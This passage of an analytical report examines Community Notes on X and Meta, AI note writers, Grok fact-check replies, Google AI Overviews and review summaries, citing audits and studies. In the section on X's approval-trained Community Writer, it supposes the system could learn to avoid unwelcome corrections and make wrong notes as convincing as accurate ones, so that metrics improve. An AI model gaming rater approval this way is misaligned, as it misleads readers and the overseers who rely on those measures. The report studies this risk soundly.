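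Notes stay hidden for lack of ratings more often than this case suggests. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had failed only the quality threshold and found that 34% would pass with enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no more ratings from established contributors after the first day. Truong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by running X's published code on simulated ratings. The algorithm hid 1.3% of the helpful notes when every rater rated every note, but more than 40% when ratings were as sparse as they are on X, even though all the raters were honest. The simulated notes also varied more in quality in the second case, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole difference.

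Laprevotte proposes showing a note once it has stronger support than several notes that X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have shown 35,945 that X did not. Raters drawn from across the user population graded these extra notes about as highly as the notes that only X's algorithm showed. The raters graded helpfulness, so the test does not establish how many of the extra notes were true.

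Notes that do appear often come late. On average they appeared 26 hours after the post, in data up to January 2025. That is faster than professionals, whose median fact-check during the 2022 US midterms came four days after the false story first appeared. But Laprevotte cites research in which about 80% of a post's engagement was over by the time its note appeared. Miller and colleagues cite a 46% drop in reposts once a note is attached. If the same drop applied to all of the remaining engagement, the note would prevent only

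0.20 × 0.46 ≈ 9%

of the post's total. A note that arrived after half of the engagement would prevent 23%.

### AI systems that write notes

In September 2025, X began to let AI systems propose notes. It labels these notes as AI-written, and the volunteers who rate human notes also rate these, under the same algorithm. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined 423,915 notes from the first seven months and found that AI notes were twice as likely as human ones to be shown. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts and found that the AI notes were less likely to be shown.

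| | R Street Institute: AI notes | R Street Institute: human notes | Li and Bakker: AI notes | Li and Bakker: human notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to everyone | 18.0% | 8.9% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Final verdict of "not helpful" | 2.3% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 50.6% | 42.4% | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the contradiction. X gives AI writers lists of posts on which users have requested a note or shown other signs of doubt, while people can write about any post, including obscure ones that few raters will see. R Street's human group also includes automated notes. Many of its notes cite a service called Web3 Antivirus, and Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that this company posts notes automatically.

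On posts that had both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came before the AI's, and the median human note collected 51 ratings compared with 22 for the AI's. Li and Bakker therefore also compared 108,169 individual ratings. Politically neutral raters rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. The difference was nearly the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When a rater judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest, a real but small advantage.

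Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language. But when they criticised a note, they were about as likely to mark it "incorrect" if an AI had written it (24.0%) as if a person had (22.6%), and chance could explain the difference. They were more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim.

Li and Bakker work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the AI note writer they tested, and thank members of X's team for discussions. R Street is a think tank that uses its results to argue against European-style rules for platforms and against state AI laws. Both of these studies, and the one by Miller and colleagues, measured what raters liked and did not have experts check whether the AI notes were true.

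### A writer trained to win approval

Miller and colleagues describe X's own AI system, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings.

The system achieves this by predicting approval at every step. One model picks out posts that are likely to get a successful note. Two versions of Grok, the language model that X's parent company makes, then research the post and draft notes. One version was trained further on what people found helpful in the past. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, and one of these compares each draft with up to 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A final model tracks incoming ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June, about 240,000 drafts led to about 40,000 submitted notes, of which 3,600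 were shown.

X's rules reward this selectivity. An AI writer's hit rate is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% can write 500.

Selecting for approval saves volunteers' time and encourages neutral, well-sourced notes, but it also teaches the AI writer its raters' shared errors. If both sides believe a falsehood, they will reject notes that correct it, and a model trained on their ratings will learn to stop writing them. It will also learn to avoid facts that one side refuses to accept. A system that skips posts where it expects no agreement would have proposed fewer notes about the Pratt rumour, and the corrections it never wrote would not appear in the data as rejected notes.

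The training could also make wrong notes harder to spot. Suppose 5% of proposed notes are wrong, and raters approve 20% of the accurate notes but only 5% of the wrong ones. The share of shown notes that are wrong is then

0.05 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 1.3%.

If the writer learns to make its wrong notes as convincing as its accurate ones, the share rises to 5%. Approval rates would also rise, so X's usual measures of success would improve.

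### Who writes the notes

Indicator found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind such accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. R Street also believed that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI writers, and used this to argue against regulation that might burden them.

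In October, however, after X's engineers had published their paper and code, DiResta and Indicator's Alexios Mantzarlis reported in *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026) that X itself runs the six dominant accounts. In September these accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes X showed. DiResta has a stake in the matter because she runs a much smaller AI writer, described in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026). But the central finding doesn't depend on her word, because X's code lists the accounts.

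About 9% of the notes from X's accounts succeed, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some prolific humans. DiResta and Mantzarlis attribute X's dominance to scale and access, since outsiders have to pay for Grok and for searches of X's posts. Miller and colleagues reply in effect that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else and has to meet the same quotas. Both can be true, because X and outsiders can follow the same rules but face different costs.

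Miller and colleagues also describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and report that the number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. If X's accounts wrote 55% of the notes in September 2026, then everyone else wrote 45%, and

0.45 × 1.86 ≈ 0.84.

Other writers therefore had about 16% fewer notes shown than a year earlier, when only people were officially writing notes. AI may not be the cause, because volunteers were already leaving. Truong and colleagues report that the share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

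### What the human raters can catch

The strongest argument for this arrangement is that X cannot publish an AI note unless volunteers on both sides approve it. This protects against a slanted writer, because if Grok leaned left or right, one side would rate its notes poorly and the algorithm would attribute the remaining support to viewpoint. The arrangement also produces more corrections. The Community Writer was first with a surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed one. Of the posts that ended up with a shown note, 42% had only AI proposals.

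The protection is weaker against ordinary factual mistakes. A rater who opens the links in a note sees the evidence its writer selected, so fifty raters may be like jurors who all share one body of evidence. They can notice that a source does not support the note, but they may never see the source that contradicts it. X has a tool that drafts notes for people to improve, a process studied in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). In the Pratt case, the tool checked whether the screenshot was genuine. It was, so the draft supported the false rumour and cited NBC News and Wikipedia. The tool later corrected the draft, and X never showed the wrong version.

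AI writers may also rely on the same sources. DiResta's system often cannot open the websites of state and local governments, because they block automated visitors, so it can use their information only after a journalist or fact-checker repeats it. If other AI writers have the same problem, they will depend on the same few news outlets, and several AI notes that agree may all be based on one article. Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, and most of the AI notes here come from versions of a single model. Human contributors are not fully independent of AI either, since 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's data cited Grok.

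Raters are also scarce. In October, 88% of all notes were waiting for more ratings. R Street counted 304 volunteer ratings for every AI note shown on X and 908 for every human one, so AI writers may make better use of raters' time. R Street proposes adding AI raters, whose ratings would count less than people's. That would shorten the queue, but it would weaken the check if AI raters missed the same mistakes as the AI writers.

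Thin ratings make manipulation easier too. Indicator found five accounts that worked together to protect Conservative politicians from corrections during the 2024 British election. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts, and an unusually high share of those notes lost their helpful status. Laprevotte's formula shows how so few people could matter. A note with 20 ratings and r = 0.65 scores

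0.65 × 20 / 29 ≈ 0.45.

Five "not helpful" ratings from people who were expected to give 0.3 lower it to

(13 − 5 × 0.3) / 34 ≈ 0.34,

and the note disappears. With 200 ratings, the same five people would lower the score only from 0.62 to 0.60. Truong and colleagues found that the whole system broke down in simulations when about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes. X filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdict, but at that point the bad raters had begun to determine the verdict. A 12% share of all raters would be hard to organise on X, while five accounts on one politician's posts evidently is not.

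Manipulators can also pretend to be on the other side. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so someone can rate unimportant notes as an opponent would, then support their own side's notes and make it look as if the two sides agree.

Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. The interviewees mostly thought that volunteers and AI suited quick corrections of simple claims, and that professionals should handle contested or high-stakes ones. They have an interest in that conclusion, but the record on X partly supports it. Notes have done well on vaccine claims with plenty of good sources and badly on the Pratt rumour, where the evidence was just as clear but one side had a reason to reject it. Professional checks can appear without approval from both sides, although people who distrust the checkers may still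 ignore them.

### Meta's notes in the 2026 midterms

Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with notes from users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote under the new system. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta showed in the month before the election. X showed roughly 7,000 notes in four weeks of June, an estimate based on the Community Writer's 3,600 notes being 52% of the total.

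About a quarter of Meta's notes (1,669) concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had told its professional fact-checkers not to check. Many others offered unnecessary context or opinion rather than fact-checks. The share for politics is approximate because Mantzarlis used a language model to sort the notes by topic, and he agreed with it on 90% of those he checked. Mantzarlis was the founding director of the International Fact-Checking Network, an association of fact-checking organisations like those Meta dropped.

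These notes had already passed Meta's test, which requires agreement between people who usually disagree. Such a test can therefore favour a harmless remark over a correction, because nobody has a partisan reason to vote against a remark that contradicts no one.

Meta has also begun to test its notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, although its Oversight Board says that they are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking. The board understood Meta to have promised as much data as X publishes, including ratings and the history of each note, but so far Meta publishes only the successful notes from the previous 24 hours. Because X releases its rejected notes, DiResta could show that raters had deadlocked over 51 accurate notes about the Pratt rumour. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether users wrote accurate notes about an uncorrected falsehood on Facebook.

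## AI answers built from user posts and reviews: the record in use

X users who doubt a post can tag Grok in a reply and ask whether the post is true. According to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), Grok typically answered within a minute in early 2026. When a questioned post later received a visible Community Note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Unlike a note, Grok's answer reaches readers without volunteers rating it first. The same is true of Google's AI Overviews, which appear at the top of its search results, and of shopping sites' review summaries.

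### Jokes that became answers

In 2024 X launched Stories, short news summaries that Grok wrote from users' posts about the news, not from the news articles. The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos* reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, said Grok sometimes analysed "tens of thousands of X posts" for one summary.

That April, the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game. Fans call a bad miss a "brick", and a joke spread about someone telling the police that Thompson had vandalised their house with bricks. Downer (2024) reports in *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab ...* that users pasted the same text repeatedly. Grok turned the joke into a news item about Thompson damaging homes in Sacramento, and X ranked the item fifth among its trending stories.

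The people who pasted the joke presumably knew it was a joke, so this crowd did not share a false belief. Grok treated copies of the joke as reports of an event. The joke already mentioned a missing window and a conversation with the police, though The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* lists broken windows and a police investigation among the details Grok made up. Only other details, such as that Thompson had not commented, have no counterpart in the joke. Even in a case this simple, it is easy to blame the model for something that came from the posts.

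Google's best-known failures came a month later, and each repeated a single joke rather than an opinion shared by many users. An AI Overview advised people to mix an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. Another overview, on how many rocks a person should eat, drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Google explained in *AI Overviews* that hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, and called this kind of gap a "data void".

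### How the systems choose posts

X's parent company uses SpaceXAI's GitHub page to publish the written instructions for Grok's replies and the code that ranks posts in users' feeds. The instructions don't show which posts a search will return or how much each will count, and the company can change them overnight. PolitiFact reported that in July 2025 the company told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The same month, Willison (2025) found that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question, so one account could outweigh millions of others in those cases. The company then added an instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

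An outside test of an older version, Grok-2, was more reassuring. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute asked it about the German elections and found that it mostly cited official websites and mainstream news. She could find no pattern to which X posts it cited, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *On Musk, Grok, and the Press*.

Google says that its overviews rest on top web results, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 29.8% of the cited websites did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Google also doesn't publish its rules for when an overview appears. The AI company Oumi, which tested overviews for the New York Times, says that outsiders cannot know exactly what text the model received. That text may have included pages that the overview doesn't cite.

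### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

Researchers have mostly measured Grok's replies, not its news items. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In an early version of the study, with 100 posts, Grok's public replies agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, while two fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A later version used 188 posts and verdicts from Grok-3. For that version, Wack and Warren report agreement rates of 57.9% and 59.3%, so Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did.

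The professional fact-checkers disagreed with each other on two posts in five, and many of those posts probably have no clear verdict, so the 42% figure is not Grok's error rate. The fact-checkers' disagreement also makes matching their rate of agreement a modest achievement, and the test can't detect mistakes that Grok and the fact-checkers share.

Another comparison looks worse for Grok. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. Some of these verdicts do not conflict with the notes. Wack and Warren examined visible notes on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37.4% objected to framing, missing context, outdated information or side details rather than the central claim.

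Wack and Warren's data cover 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true, counting only those to which it gave a true or false verdict. These confirmations are useful to people who doubt an accurate post, because X's rules never allow a note that confirms a post to appear. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence. Readers of about seven in ten answers therefore could not tell whether the verdict came from an official record or from other people's posts.

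Grok sometimes relied on a good source during the 2026 war in Iran. After a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, posts claimed that footage of the attack came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. The Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeated this finding to users who asked. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by Factnameh's publisher ASL19, reports that Grok mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages in the first 40 days of the war. The count shows that many answers can depend on one newsroom, but it doesn't measure how often Grok was right, because ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned Factnameh.

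Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, a source it could learn from. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below their previous trends in the three months after Grok joined X. Other changes at X could have contributed. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), which covers 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, found that most Grok replies reached only small audiences. This limits how much any single mistake can feed back into later posts, although many people may receive the same mistake separately.

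### Search summaries that draw on forums

After the glue incident, Google limited the use of satire and of user-generated content that could give misleading advice. Reddit and the question site Quora then almost disappeared from the sources, according to Tom's Guide's *Google continues to backpedal away from AI Overviews*. In Oumi's later tests, however, Facebook and Reddit ranked second and fourth among 5,380 cited sources, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Facebook appeared in 5% of the correct answers and 7% of the wrong ones, so it can't be blamed for many of the errors.

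The mix of sources depends on the subject. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested Google with 1,508 real questions about baby care and pregnancy and found that health and wellness websites dominated. Outside health, an audit cited in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that overviews relied more on user-generated content than ordinary search results did. Xu and colleagues nevertheless rated the websites cited in overviews as more credible than those on the first page of results. But they rated whole websites, so a single score for Reddit covers both expert advice and jokes.

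Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land. In the later test, only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported by the passages they linked to. Google objected that people rarely search for the kinds of things SimpleQA asks about. The test is also less useful for detecting shared error, because obscure facts with one agreed answer probably include few popular misconceptions.

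Xu and colleagues instead used 55,393 trending searches from March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims, compared with about a third in Oumi's test, though neither figure measures whether the claims were true. Much of the difference may arise because Oumi accepted only the exact passage behind each link as support, while Xu and colleagues collected the content of the whole page. In their data, 4.1% of claims conflicted with the cited page and 7.0% concerned something the retrieved text did not address. Better sources did not reliably lead to better-supported claims, so choosing good pages and reporting them accurately seem to be separate problems.

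News answers did worse in a test by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 30 core questions. They found a significant issue, one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a serious problem in 31% and accuracy in 20%. The 20% is the better guide to accuracy because the 45% includes missing attributions as well as false statements. Broadcasters compete with these products for an audience, and the versions they tested are now more than a year old.

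### Review summaries and rare complaints

A shopping site's summary raises a different problem, because the majority and the minority can both be right. Suppose that 1,000 people review a heater and 5 of them report that it caught fire. The other 995 are not evidence against the fires, since each reviewer observed a different heater. If a system reads a random 100 of the reviews, the chance that it misses all five reports is about

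0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

A system that processes every review may still omit rare reports of fires, because its task is to summarize the general opinion. Shoppers can read the reviews themselves, but they usually can't tell which ones the model used or how much weight it gave each.

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) gives one way to measure such omissions. Raters list the distinct complaints and the distinct points of praise, then check what share of each the summary mentions. A summary that covers 80% of the praise and 50% of the complaints leans positive. Counting distinct points keeps a thousand happy customers from outweighing five unhappy ones. But the measure counts a complaint about a fire the same as one about an ugly box, so a summary could score well and still omit the fire.

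Tests on other kinds of opinion suggest that the omission is systematic. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* found that standard summaries overemphasised majority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used software to identify unusual opinions on all ten of its policy questions, and found that summaries represented them less well than other opinions. The gap averaged 0.036 on a 0-to-1 scale, far more than for random groups. This average is small, but a few opinions could still have been left out entirely.

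*REFER* (2025) describes an attempt to prevent this in which one model records how common each opinion is, a second writes the summary, a third compares the summary with those frequencies, and a fourth revises it. Aghaebe and colleagues report that methods of this type can help larger models cover minority opinions but work less consistently in small ones, which have trouble counting the opinions correctly. For the heater, even an exact count would not be enough, because the model would also have to treat a complaint from 0.5% of buyers as more important than the colour. These are researchers' own systems, so their results do not give an error rate for any particular shopping site's summaries.

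### Publishing copies on purpose

Someone who wants AI systems to repeat a falsehood can publish it on many websites. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that networks of pro-Kremlin outlets already produced such material in bulk, and that at least one site has used generative AI to produce more.

The most cited figures come from NewsGuard, which asks leading chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Claude repeated them in 10% of answers and Perplexity in almost half. In January 2026, its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% for 11 chatbots and ten claims.

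The rise in 2025 could be due to more propaganda, changes to the chatbots, or both. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers had given the chatbots access to the web and made them refuse fewer questions. A chatbot that refuses to answer can neither repeat a falsehood nor correct it. NewsGuard's rates do not apply to ordinary questions because it chooses claims that it knows to be false and widespread.

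In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared AI answers with ordinary search results, which these audits had not done. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. Six chatbots corrected the falsehood about three quarters of the time. NPR counted an AI answer as a complete failure if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search as a complete failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, even though a search engine needed only one sound link to pass. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries corrected most of the stories, but Bing's did not. In most cases, chatbots and summaries cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them.

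This is evidence that flooding affects chatbots less than NewsGuard's headline figures might suggest, at least compared with the search engines people used before. The evidence is limited because the six chatbots' 180 answers concern only 15 stories, and systems that search the same web are likely to fail on the same stories.

NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers where it failed. Those sites may have caused the failures, or they may have been almost the only ones to cover the story. Morgan Wack, who co-wrote *Fact-check?*, has found in other work that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. When a topic has few other sources, an attacker may not need to post many copies. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) mentions a BBC podcast host who influenced an overview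 with a self-published blog post.

### Separating the crowd's errors from the model's

Few of these audits can establish why an answer was wrong. If an overview wrongly states that a town's power failed at 8:40, most posts may have given that time, or the system may have picked the few that did. It may also have counted copies of one report as separate witnesses, or misread a post that gave 8:10. Each mistake needs a different remedy, but an auditor who sees only the question, the answer and a few links cannot tell which one occurred.

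The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions before and after it published corrections. After the correction about AI-made images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used the new article to answer correctly, while two other Gemini models still gave wrong answers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which 15 models judged more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Web search improved their scores only moderately, although the fact-checks were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's summaries improved their scores far more. This suggests that the models had more trouble finding the right page than understanding it, although the summaries practically contained the answers.

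A fuller test would start with questions whose correct answers are known from an independent record. Researchers would save the posts the system retrieved for each question and trace them to their original sources. They would then run the same model on different versions of those posts, repeating each run several times to average out randomness. The table gives invented results for 1,000 questions.

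| What the model reads | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The posts as the system retrieved them | 120 |
| One post per original source, with unrelated posts in place of the copies | 85 |
| The retrieved posts, edited to give the right answer | 20 |

The unrelated posts keep the text the same length, because length alone can change a model's answer. Suppose for simplicity that no step turns a right answer into a wrong one. Then 35 of the 120 errors arose because the model counted copies as extra evidence, and 20 came from the model itself, because it made them even when every relevant post was right. The other 65 depend on the posts' content rather than on repetition. To explain those, investigators would look at the posts that the system did not retrieve. If most original sources had the right answer, the system chose badly, but if most had it wrong, the crowd shared the error. Running the model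 without any posts would also identify mistakes that come from its training.

Only the companies have a full record of what their systems retrieved. Outsiders could run the test on a copy built from an open model and public posts, but the copy might choose and weigh posts differently than Grok or Google's overviews do.
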